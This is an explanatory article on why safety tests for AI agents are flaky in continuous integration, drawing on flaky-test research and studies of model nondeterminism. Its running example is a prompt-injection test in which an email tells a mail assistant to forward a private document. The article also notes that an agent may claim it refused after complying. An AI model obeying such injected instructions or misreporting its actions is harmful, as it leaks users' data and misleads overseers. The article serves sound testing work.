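# Flaky safety tests for AI agents in continuous integration, and what research on flaky tests teaches

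## Safety tests in continuous integration and what it means for one to be flaky

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of building and testing software automatically after every change. Martin Fowler's essay *Continuous Integration* (2024) describes teams whose members merge their work into a shared codebase at least once a day and check each merge with an automated build and tests. According to IEEE's *Continuous integration*, the practice developed as part of extreme programming, a software development method of the late 1990s. Before that, developers worked separately for long periods and then spent an unpredictable amount of time combining their work.

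In continuous integration (CI), a gate is a rule that blocks a change or release unless its tests give an acceptable result. Usually every test must pass; Fowler writes that "99.9% green is still red". *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) describes two such gates at Google. All of a project's tests must pass before a developer can submit a change, and again before the project is released.

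A gate like this makes sense if a failing test means that the change broke something. That assumption is unreliable for some ordinary tests, and even less reliable for safety tests of AI agents, because an agent can behave differently each time it runs.

### What a safety test of an agent consists of

An agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps, for example to send mail or run code. It takes an action, observes the result and chooses the next action. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that an agent often takes more than 40 steps to resolve an issue in a software project. The actions can be hard to reverse. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on replaying agent failures, lists refunds, trades and deleted files as examples.

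*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an agent as the combination of its prompt, its set of tools, its model (including the version and sampling settings) and the control logic that governs its steps. A change to any of these can change what the agent does, so a team has reason to run its safety tests not only when its code changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed regression suite whenever the model version, prompt templates, retrieval ranking or underlying document collection changes.

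A safety test has five parts: a scenario, tools, the model, a judge and a pass rule. The scenario is the situation and the request that the agent faces. The tools are usually simulated, so that a failed test does no damage. The judge, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the run was a violation, meaning that the agent did what the test forbids. The pass rule turns one or more of these verdicts into a pass or a fail.

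The judge needs to examine the right evidence, because what an agent says it did may differ from what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment afterwards. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Likewise, in a safety test, an agent may write that it refused a request after carrying it out.

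### The mail assistant

For example, a test might involve an assistant that can read, search, draft and send a user's mail. The test puts a message from an outsider in the inbox, with an instruction to forward a private document to the outsider's address. The user then asks for a summary of the day's mail. The judge is a short program that checks the simulated outbox and counts the run as a violation if the assistant forwarded the document. This kind of attack is a prompt injection, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes as slipping past a model's instructions through manipulated input, such as hidden text on a webpage.

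The violation rate, q, is the probability that one run of a given test ends in a violation. For the mail assistant, q is 2%. A developer then edits the prompt, perhaps to shorten it, and q rises to 10%. This edit is a regression, meaning a change that makes behaviour worse.

The numbers are illustrative, but 2% is plausible. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for attacks hidden in content that three GPT-5.6 models processed. Anthropic reported rates of 1.4% to 2.4% in browser use for four older Claude models with improved safeguards. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases in a general test that allowed fifteen attempts, and in none of 129 browser scenarios. These figures do not all measure the same thing, so they support little more than the order of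 magnitude.

A prompt edit can do far more damage than the one in the example. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) ran CI gates on a system that routes support tickets and tested a prompt with key safety constraints removed. The share of runs that complied with policy fell by 0.97 on one ticket dataset and 0.93 on the other, with 60 tickets sampled from each. Almost any gate would catch a drop that large, but a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 10% is harder to detect and probably closer to what a well-meant edit causes.

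### The standard definition and three cases

*A Survey of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 76 papers and found that definitions vary a little. Some researchers count only tests with timing or concurrency problems. Most call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail while the test code and the code it exercises stay the same, whatever the cause.

The mail test is flaky by this definition because it fails about twice in a hundred runs on unchanged software. The label doesn't identify the cause, and who should fix the problem depends on whether the harness times out, the agent really does forward the document in 2% of runs, or the provider changed the model overnight.

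A safety test can fail because of a timeout in the harness, the program that runs the test. Suppose the simulated mail server stalls and the harness gives up after 30 seconds. The test fails even though the assistant forwarded nothing. The fault is in the test, and the harness needs fixing. Ordinary software has many similar cases. Parry and colleagues show a test from the PySyft project that required an operation to finish within a set time, so its result depended on the speed of the machine. The developers eventually deleted the test.

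Timeouts still need some care, because a stalled run can also produce a pass that the agent did not earn. If the harness stops the run before the assistant forwards anything, the outbox is empty and the judge finds no violation. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) takes a cautious approach and counts a safety test as failed when the grader could not reach a verdict. This causes some needless failures but prevents violations from passing because the judge is broken.

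A timeout can also come from a weakness in the product rather than the test. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a printing test in Chromium, the open-source browser project that Google mainly maintains. The test timed out after 31 seconds, then passed on the second try in 15. The developers traced the problem to a huge memory allocation that intermittently crashed the browser's graphics process.

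A safety test can be flaky because the agent itself commits the violation in, say, 2% of runs. The harness works and the judge is right, but the assistant forwards the document in some runs and not in others, so the varying result accurately reflects the product's behavior. Engineers knew this situation before language models. Listfield (2017) wrote in *Where do our flaky tests come from?* that if the root cause is nondeterminism in production code, ignoring the test means ignoring a production bug. A reply in the comment thread on the Google Testing Blog gives a figure from one Google team. When a stable test turned flaky and engineers could trace this to a specific code change, the cause was a bug in production code one time in six. The share is presumably higher for agents, because so much of the randomness is in the product.

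Some writers conclude that the word "flaky" no longer fits. In *evals are not flaky tests*, t0yv0 (2025) treats each pass or fail as one toss of a biased coin, which helps to estimate an unknown probability but proves nothing alone. On this view, retrying is reasonable when the randomness comes from outside the system under test, such as a vendor's service that occasionally drops out. An agent's randomness comes from inside the system. Bhardwaj goes further and calls non-determinism a feature of such systems that testing has to accommodate. That seems right for a capability test, but a 2% chance that the mail assistant will leak a private document should not be called a feature. The mail assistant's test still meets the definition of flaky, though "flaky" should not be taken to mean "badly written" here.

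Suppose the agent's model changes overnight. The mail test failed about one run in fifty on Monday and fails one run in five on Tuesday, though nobody has touched the repository. Bhardwaj gives a similar illustration, in which an agent routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% by Wednesday, after the provider silently updates the model. Whether the test counts as flaky depends on what "the same software" covers. The test looks flaky if the phrase covers only the team's own code, but if it covers everything that determines the agent's behaviour, including the model, the test has detected a real change in the software.

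The wider reading is the useful one for agents. Song treats a provider's forced model migration as a release, so the team records the new model in a manifest, alongside the prompts, tool schemas and other versioned parts, and verifies the agent again. Without such a record, people tend to blame whoever had just submitted a change.

The three cases can look the same from a single failed run. Huo and colleagues note that developers may be unable to distinguish a genuine defect from a sampling artifact, an environmental condition or some mixture of them. A timeout is usually visible in the transcript, but telling an old 2% failure rate from a new 10% one takes repeated runs with everything, including the model, held fixed. Robinson and Sexton, two Microsoft engineers, describe much the same difficulty in conventional software in *Better Flaky Failure Analysis*. They ask whether a failure comes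 from a recent change or was already occurring at some low frequency, and report that the unclear signal leads teams to miss regressions.

### False alarms and missed regressions

A gate can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the gate blocks a change that did not make the agent less safe. Chromium's *Flake Portal* calls this a "false rejection" when a flaky test causes it. A missed regression occurs when the gate passes a change that made the agent less safe.

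Suppose the gate runs the mail test once per change and blocks on a violation. A harmless change, which leaves q at 2%, has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a failure unrelated to the developer's work. The bad prompt edit, with q at 10%, still passes 90% of the time.

In a false alarm of this kind, the assistant really did forward the document, and the alarm is false only in the sense that the edit didn't cause the failure. Song's method gives prohibited actions zero tolerance, so an assistant with a known 2% rate of such actions should not ship, whichever edit was under test. That standard makes sense for deciding whether a product is safe enough to release. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular edit made things worse, because it will keep blocking harmless edits until somebody fixes the old weakness, though some teams may want that pressure.

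Most remedies for flakiness reduce either false alarms or missed bugs and increase the other. Micco describes an option at Google to mark a test as flaky, so that it reports a failure only if it fails three times in a row. Applied to the mail test, this would cut false alarms from 2% to fewer than one in 100,000 harmless changes, but it would also let the bad edit through 99.9% of the time. If the gate instead requires five runs without a violation, the bad edit passes only 59% of the time, but the gate blocks nearly 10% of harmless changes. One commenter on the Google Testing Blog thread doubted that a single test can generally achieve both low noise and a low rate of escaped bugs, and described using different tests for different purposes.

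Some changes reduce false alarms without hiding violations. Repairing the stalled mail server is one, because the failures it caused were unrelated to the agent's behavior. Basing each decision on many more runs, and adjusting the threshold to match, can reduce both false alarms and missed violations, but it takes more time and money.

A flaky test is different from a flaky failure. Flakiness is a lasting property of a test, while a flaky failure is a single failing run that was not caused by a fault in the tested change. A flaky test can also fail because of a real fault. Haben and colleagues found that, in Chromium, tests that had been flaky at some point revealed more than a third of all regression faults. A team that dismisses a failure because the test has a history of flakiness could therefore miss a real fault.

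Chromium's CI labels a test flaky and lets the build through if the test fails and then passes on a rerun (a repeat on unchanged software) within the same build. This rule is misleading for the mail assistant. After the bad edit, a rerun still passes nine times in ten, so a pass on the second try is poor evidence that the edit was harmless. Out of a hundred runs after the edit, about ten fail. About two of those would have failed anyway, and the edit causes the other eight. A given transcript may not show which kind of failure it records, so with an agent like this, testers can often tell what proportion of failures is flaky but not whether a particular failure is.

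### Fifty tests at 2%

A 2% rate sounds tolerable for one test. Suites have many tests, however, and under the usual gate a single failure fails the build. If N independent tests each fail with probability q, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If 50 tests each fail independently 2% of the time, the chance that at least one fails in a given build is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A team that runs twenty builds a day would see roughly thirteen fail with nothing newly wrong. To lower that chance to 10%, each test could fail no more than about 0.2% of the time. For 1,024 tests, t0yv0 calculates a limit of about one failure in 10,000 runs.

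The formula assumes that tests fail independently, which is not quite true of tests that share one model and one mail server. When their failures cluster, fewer builds fail, but each failing build contains more failures, so flakiness is still a nuisance. Micco gives a similar example from Google, in which a project with about 1,000 tests and 1.5% flaky results can expect about 15 failures to investigate before a release.

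*Flaky tests*, a page in the documentation of the widely used Python testing tool pytest, warns that flaky tests lead developers to mistrust test results and then overlook genuine failures. Micco reports that developers at Google sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and only later realised that their code had caused it.

Suppose the bad prompt edit raises only the mail test's violation rate, from 2% to 10%, while the other 49 tests stay at 2%. The share of failing builds then rises from 64% to 67%. A developer who watches only whether builds pass or fail would have almost no chance of noticing that the assistant has become five times as likely to leak the document.

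## What studies of ordinary software found about flaky tests

*An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, by Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014), was the first extensive study of flaky tests. The researchers searched the commit messages of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts more than 150 open-source projects, for "intermit" or "flak". They found 1,129 commits, of which 486 seemed to fix distinct flaky tests. They read 201 of these, from 51 projects, and could determine the cause of the flakiness in 161.

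### Causes and repairs

In 74 of the 161 cases, the test started an operation and used the result without properly waiting for it. One test for HBase, a database, paused for two seconds and then checked that a server was online, so it failed whenever the server took longer to respond. Another 32 cases involved threads that interfered with each other. In 19, the result depended on the order in which the tests ran, because one test relied on data that another had changed or was supposed to create. The network accounted for 10 cases. Random numbers accounted for 4, including a test that failed only when a randomly generated byte was zero.

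The HBase developers removed the flakiness by replacing the pause with a call that waits until the server responds, with a three-minute limit so that the test could not hang. In 20 other cases, developers added or lengthened a fixed pause, which only made failures rarer. Every fix for a threading or ordering problem removed the flakiness completely. Developers took 388 days on average to fix a test, and 126 of the 161 tests had been flaky since they were first written.

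Some of these tests pointed to real bugs. In 38 of the 161 cases, developers changed the tested code as well as the test, and 94% of those changes fixed a bug. That is more than one in five of all the fixes, close to the one in six that a Google team found for stable tests that turned flaky. According to a reply under Micco's blog post, Google kept no accurate count of how often its flaky tests were masking bugs.

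The Apache sample contains only flaky tests that developers fixed. Developers may be quicker to fix a test that points to a bug in the product, in which case the one-in-five figure is too high for flaky tests in general. Some reported fixes also don't work. In *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests* (2020), Lam, Muşlu and colleagues reran tests from Microsoft projects and found that some developers had lengthened a waiting time and declared the test fixed, though it still failed as often as before. The study also confirmed that asynchronous waiting was the leading cause of flaky tests in six Microsoft projects, so the ranking of causes holds outside open-source software too.

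### How common flaky tests are

The best-known prevalence figures come from Google and are now ten years old. Micco reported in 2016 that almost 16% of Google's tests had some flakiness and that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result. Flaky tests were involved in 84% of changes from passing to failing. Some of these failures may have been real, so engineers usually had to work out whether a change had caused a new failure. They were fixing flaky tests about as fast as new ones appeared, so the rate stayed roughly level.

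A year later, Listfield's post on the Google Testing Blog reported that about 63,000 of 4.2 million tests, or less than 2%, had a flaky run in one week. That is much lower than Micco's 16%, but Google's tests had probably not improved that much. Micco gave no time window, and a test that fails once in several hundred runs can look stable for a week and flaky over a year.

Listfield's more useful finding is that larger tests flake more. Over that week, 0.5% of small tests, 1.6% of medium tests and 14% of large tests were flaky. Tests that used certain tools also flaked more, and about a quarter of those that ran on the Android emulator were flaky, but much of the difference between tools came from the size of the tests that used them. A safety test of an agent is large by these standards, since it runs a whole agent, several simulated tools and often a second model as judge. It would probably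 be prone to flake even if the model always gave the same answer.

*Root Causing Flaky Tests in a Large-Scale Industrial Setting* (Lam, Godefroid and colleagues, 2019) followed five Microsoft projects for a month and found that 4.6% of the tests were flaky. Depending on the project, 14% to 52% of failing builds had at least one flaky failure. The number of flaky tests was a poor guide to this share. The project at 14% had 2,165 flaky tests, largely because of a single bad change, while the project at 52% had only 125. The researchers also reran the flaky tests 100 times on a local machine, and 86% showed no flakiness, so a developer who cannot reproduce a failure locally has learned very little about its cause.

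*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) provides newer data from GitHub's built-in CI service. It covers 4.9 million builds from 1,960 Java projects, collected between September 2023 and August 2024. Ge and Zhang excluded builds that ran again only because a maintainer had to approve them first, which left about 52,600 builds that somebody chose to rerun. Of these, 68% were flaky, meaning that at least one job both passed and failed on the same code. Just over half of the projects had a flaky build. Flaky builds made up only 0.7% of all builds, but this is a minimum because flakiness can't be detected this way in builds that nobody reruns.

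Tests caused 65% of the flaky failures that Ge and Zhang classified. Network problems caused another 16%, and trouble fetching software dependencies about 6%. About 1% came from exceeding an outside service's request limit. That share would presumably be larger for a test suite that calls a hosted language model thousands of times.

*On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that 3.5% of CI runs at Google fail because of flakiness. This and the earlier percentages count different things (tests, runs, builds, failing builds), so they show that the problem persists but not whether it has grown or shrunk since 2016.

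### Tests that fail once in thousands of runs

Most of these studies identified a test as flaky when it failed and later passed, which misses tests that rarely fail. Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*, ran the test suites of 44 Java modules 4,000 times each. They found 107 flaky tests in 26 of the modules. Half failed in fewer than 0.5% of runs, and the lowest failure rate was one in 4,000 runs.

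The formula for a suite of many tests also applies to many runs of one test. If a test fails in 0.5% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 5% in ten runs and 39% in a hundred. If a test fails once in 4,000 runs, it takes about 12,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

For *FlakeFlagger* (2021), Alshammari, Morris and colleagues ran the test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times, which took more than five years of computing time. Of the 22,245 tests, 811 (3.6%) were flaky. The researchers estimate that 10 runs would have exposed about a quarter of the flaky tests, 100 runs 45% and 1,000 runs 67%.

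Even 10,000 runs missed some tests known to be flaky. An earlier project had identified 70 flaky tests in the same software versions, not counting those that depended on test order, and only 28 of them flaked again. Alshammari and colleagues checked the old logs by hand and confirmed that the tests they had missed were flaky. So a long clean record shows that failures are rare under the conditions of those runs, but this may not hold on a different machine or network, or under a different load.

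Such rare failures are a problem for safety tests. If the mail assistant forwarded the private document once in 4,000 runs instead of once in 50, hardly any CI suite would ever catch it. Yet an assistant that met 100,000 such messages a day would leak about 25 documents daily.

A test's failure rate can also depend on which tests ran before it. In the 4,000-run study, Lam and colleagues could compare test orders for 98 tests, and the failure rates of 70 differed significantly between orders. One test with a time limit failed in 39% of runs on its own but in only 11% as part of its suite, because earlier tests had already triggered Java's just-in-time compiler, so the server started faster. In another module, three tests created a marker file for every network port they used and never deleted it. After about 50 rounds they had used up all 152 permitted ports and all three then failed every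 time, which looks random in the results but is entirely predictable.

### Machine-learning software

Machine-learning code is the closest precedent for agents because, unlike most of the software in these studies, it often isn't meant to give the same answer every time. Dutta, Shi and colleagues, in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (2020), searched 345 projects that build on four machine-learning and statistics frameworks, including PyTorch. They found 75 bug reports and commits that dealt with flaky tests, from 20 of the projects.

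In 45 of the 75, the cause was randomness in the algorithm, compared with 4 cases of randomness among the 161 from Apache. One test trained a program to play a simple balancing game and required an average score above 20. During training the program sometimes picks a random move, so the score varies and occasionally falls below 20 even when the code is correct.

Developers most often adjusted the threshold, which they did in 15 of 79 fixes (four of the 75 cases had two fixes each). In one project, a test required that a model's accuracy on images altered to fool it stay below 6%. The accuracy was sometimes higher, so the developers raised the limit to 7%. In 10 cases developers removed or disabled the test, and in another 10 they marked it as flaky so that a failure triggers a rerun. In total, 35 of the 79 fixes made the test easier to pass, removed it or disabled it, while only 22 repaired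 a mistake in the test or the product.

If the original threshold was a guess, correct code may fail the test regularly, and loosening the threshold removes that noise. But a threshold loose enough to stop the failures may also let a real decline through, and a developer who has seen two or three failures cannot tell how loose is too loose.

Dutta and colleagues built a tool called FLASH, which finds assertions that compare a computed value with a limit or an approximate target. It runs each test repeatedly, giving the random number generator a different starting number, or seed, each time, and records the computed value. It also records the seed, which determines the generator's whole sequence, so a developer can replay any failing run exactly.

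FLASH starts with 30 runs and adds 10 at a time, up to 500, until the values settle. To judge this it compares the average of the first 10% of the values with the average of the last 50%:

z = (mean of early values − mean of late values) / √(Var_early + Var_late)

By default, FLASH stops once z falls below 1. It then uses the recorded values to estimate how likely the assertion is to fail. For an assertion that x must be below a limit θ, this probability is 1 − P(x < θ). FLASH flags the test if any run failed or if the estimated probability is above a level the user sets.

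On current versions of the projects, FLASH found 11 flaky tests that nobody had reported, and developers confirmed 10 of them. It needed about 45 runs per assertion on average. Most assertions gave the same value every time, probably because developers had fixed the random seed inside the test, which FLASH does not override. The researchers removed those seeds in two projects. In one, a geometry library, this exposed a precision problem with one of the library's three computing backends, and the developers accepted a looser tolerance. The other project's developers rejected a looser tolerance because they wanted the test to fail whenever the sequence of random numbers changed, so that they could look at every failure themselves. Preferring false alarms to missed regressions is reasonable for a team that investigates each failure.

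FLASH's method would work less well on the mail test, which gives only a pass or a fail. FLASH does well with few runs because it uses computed values, which carry more information. A score that swings between 21 and 40 is clearly at risk of dropping below 20, even if it has never done so. If the mail test has a violation rate of 2%, there is a 55% chance that 30 runs contain no violation. A tool that worked like FLASH would then stop after 30 identical verdicts and report the test as stable.

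### Flakiness in tests that language models write

Language models now write many tests. Berndt and colleagues asked two models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, to extend existing test files for four database systems, and ran each new test 30 times. They found 115 flaky tests, 72 of which depended on a query returning its rows in a particular order, which the database did not guarantee. Another requested 10,000 random numbers and checked that a measure of their spread was exactly 250.

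The flakiness rates were low, and not always higher than those of the existing tests. For SAP HANA, a commercial database, 0.29% of GPT-4o's passing tests and 0.39% of Mistral's were flaky, against 0.07% of the existing tests. For MySQL, the two models' rates were 0.18% and 0.71%, against 0.61% for the existing tests. All of these figures are too low, because thirty runs will miss most tests that fail rarely. Both models are much less capable than current ones, which may write fewer flaky tests.

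Berndt and colleagues also added a flaky check, which failed at random half the time, to the existing tests before showing them to the models. The models copied it into about two-thirds of the new SAP HANA tests and half of the new MySQL tests. This result may also apply to later models, because teams still give models their existing tests as examples. A team that wants a model to write more safety tests should fix the flaky ones first.

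### What carries over to tests of agents

The common causes of flaky tests in ordinary software all have counterparts in agent tests. A judge may inspect the simulated outbox before the mail server has finished sending, and so miss a forwarded document. The remedy, as with the HBase server, is to wait until the agent has stopped and the mail queue is empty, rather than for a fixed time. Shared state can cause both false failures and false passes. If nobody clears the outbox between runs, one forwarded document makes every later run look like a violation. If an earlier test deletes the outsider's message, the mail test passes without exposing the agent to the attack.

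Network failures and request limits affect agent tests much as they affect other tests that depend on an outside service. Fixing these problems makes the tests more reliable without hiding anything the agent did.

In a database test, sorting the rows before comparing them is usually harmless, but the order of messages in an inbox may influence whether the model follows an instruction hidden in one of them. Fixing the order makes the test more repeatable but leaves other orders untested, so a team might want several versions of the test with different orders.

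Luo and colleagues describe regression testing as assuming that an unmodified test always passes or always fails on the same code, which does not hold for agents. Under that assumption, flakiness is a defect, and after a proper repair a failure again means that something broke. With an agent, a team can repair every wait, clear every outbox and fix every test-order dependency, and the assistant will still forward the document in 2% of runs.

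Ordinary software can also vary without being wrong. Some of the Apache tests were flaky because the code had several correct behaviours and the test accepted only some of them, and the repair was to accept them all. The same repair works for the mail assistant's summaries, which can be worded in many acceptable ways, but not for forwarding the document, which is never acceptable. Somebody has to decide how high the rate of forwarding may go before the test fails. Raising that limit from 2% to 3% because the test keeps failing is the same kind of edit as raising an accuracy limit from 6% to 7%, but it allows the assistant to leak the document in an additional 1% of runs.

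## Randomness in the model, the agent's run and the judge

The mail assistant's behaviour will vary between runs even when its prompt, inbox and model version are identical. The differences start with random sampling of the model's next word or rounding errors on the server that runs it, and the agent's loop can turn them into different actions. If another model judges the run, its verdict can also vary, even when the agent's actions are the same.

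### How a model picks its next token

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a single step for a customer-support agent. The model gives every candidate token a score. In their simplified example there are only four candidates, and each starts a different action: looking up the order (score 2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking a question (1.0) or denying the request (−1.0). A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

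p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness the model uses. The same four scores give quite different probabilities at different temperatures:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

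The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. Each token has a slice of that range as wide as its probability, and the software picks the token whose slice contains the number. It adds the token to the text, and the model scores the candidates for the next one. A seed can fix the sequence of random numbers, so the same seed and the same probabilities give the same token. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 1. At exactly zero, most software skips the random draw and always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

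At a temperature of 1.0, this agent denies the request about once in 50 runs, and the mail assistant forwards the document equally often. Suppose the mail assistant's decision depended on one token, with a 2% probability of forwarding. Halving the temperature to 0.5 would cut that probability to about 0.04%, and doubling it to 2.0 would raise it to 12.5%. But if forwarding were the more likely choice, with a probability of 60%, halving the temperature would raise that to 69%, and greedy decoding would raise it to 100%. Real violations usually depend on many tokens, so this example is simplified, but it shows that a violation rate measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

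### Why temperature zero still varies

Greedy decoding often gives different text for the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers sent a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

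The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can change the last digits of the scores.

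Thinking Machines found that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt because the server processes requests together in batches of varying size. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The mail test's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server. Another common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that when a model generates text, repeating the same calculation on the same chip gives exactly the same result. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

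A change in the last digits of the token scores matters only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how such a change can swap them, and notes that regression suites and model judges are among the systems that rely on greedy decoding being repeatable. A long answer has many near-ties, and after one swap the model continues from a different text.

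Hardware can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. According to a summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9%. The outputs of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, diverged on nearly every problem within about 100 tokens.

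These differences also affect safety verdicts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, using greedy decoding. Depending on the model, only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical from one run to the next, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts flipped. The flips nearly cancelled out, so the average result barely moved. That helps when comparing models by their averages, but a single flip can still fail a build if the gate requires every test to pass. At the same flip rates, a suite of 50 safety tests would average about 0.5 to 2 changed verdicts per build.

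### How one token changes what an agent does

A different token may change only the wording of a chat reply, but in an agent it can change the next action and therefore what the model reads afterward. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a few tokens determine whether a support agent looks up an order or escalates the case. Two runs that started identically then work with different information.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced a case like this at temperature zero. An agent had to add a method to a class in Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning. They diverged at the 94th, where the agent planned to search for the class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it then searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke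 the code. In the second, it searched the whole directory, explored more of the code and fixed the issue.

Runs usually diverge early. With one of the agents in the study, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token at a temperature of 1.0. Greedy decoding, at temperature zero, only delayed that point to the 56th token. Agents produce so much text that divergence is likely even when each token rarely differs. If each token had a 0.1% chance of differing, two runs would still match after 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, but almost never after 10,000.

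The agent's surroundings also add variation. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, webpages, clocks, timeouts and retries, which a seed for the model can't control. Some tests also use a second model to simulate the user. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools over long conversations, the simulated user writes a new message each turn in response to what the agent just did. Two runs of the same scenario can therefore produce different conversations, and the agent may behave differently because it received different messages. This variation is realistic, but it makes a change in the agent harder to detect.

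Violations can also come late in a run. Among 16 unsafe runs that *BLINDSPOT* examined turn by turn, none had gone wrong by the fourth turn, half had by the eleventh, and the last went wrong at the nineteenth. A test that stops after a few turns may look stable because it ends before any violation occurs.

### How much the scores of identical agents differ

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the combined effect on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent tries to fix, with automated tests to check the fixes. They tested three open-weight models, each with two scaffolds (the programs that run the model in a loop and give it tools), at temperature zero and at the temperature the model's developers recommend. They ran each of the 12 combinations through the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

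The best and worst of ten identical evaluations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A developer who ran the benchmark once before a change and once after could easily see a three-point gain even if the change had no effect. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread for any of the agents, but it changed how well some of them worked. One agent solved an average of 31.4% of the issues at a temperature of 1.0 and only 20.4% at zero. Testing such an agent at zero is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work when deployed at 1.0.

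The study also reports two measures that describe repeated runs better than an average does. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a task succeeded in c of m runs, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For a task that succeeded in nine of ten runs, pass@5 is 100%, because any five runs include a success. Pass^5 is 126/252, or 50%, because half of the possible sets of five include the failure.

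One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the issues in an average run, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. A stronger agent, built on Devstral-2, averaged 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If every issue had been equally hard for the weaker agent, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together, so the agent must solve some issues nearly every time and others almost never. Safety scenarios probably vary in the same way, in which case we can infer little about any particular scenario from an average violation rate.

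*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that the two measures suit different operational questions, and advises choosing the one whose failures resemble those in deployment. Pass@k suits a coding agent whose user can discard four bad patches and keep the fifth, but a user cannot discard a leaked document. If a success means a run without a violation, a gate that requires five clean runs uses pass^5 and would catch the mail assistant's bad prompt edit about four times in ten. A gate based on pass@5 would almost never catch it, because the assistant's pass@5 is above 99.99% with or without the edit.

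This study measured how well agents fix bugs, so its results don't show how often an agent does something forbidden. Runs of a safety test should diverge in the same way, because the test uses the same kind of loop, but the effect on the verdict could be smaller or larger. It would be smaller if, for example, a well-trained assistant summarised the mail in a hundred different ways but never forwarded the document.

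### Refusals that change from run to run

The most detailed data on safety decisions come from chat models. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters). Each model received each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as refusing, partly complying or complying.

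Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Across the five seeds at a single temperature, the range was 5% to 12% at temperature zero and 13% to 24% at 1.0. Although labels varied more at 1.0 than at zero, the models complied least often at 1.0, and Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to help anyone.

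Many of the flips are also fairly mild. A request counts as a flip even if a model refused it 19 times and partly answered it once. If partial answers count as refusals, the average flip rate across models falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, with 89% falling below Larsen's stability threshold, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Responses seem to vary most where it is least clear that answering would be harmful.

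Larsen also measured how reliable a single run is. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in this part of the study, the label from a single run matched the "ground truth" 92.5% of the time. With the temperature held fixed, the match rate was 98.7% at zero and 90.3% at 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends one run per request for greedy decoding and more at higher temperatures.

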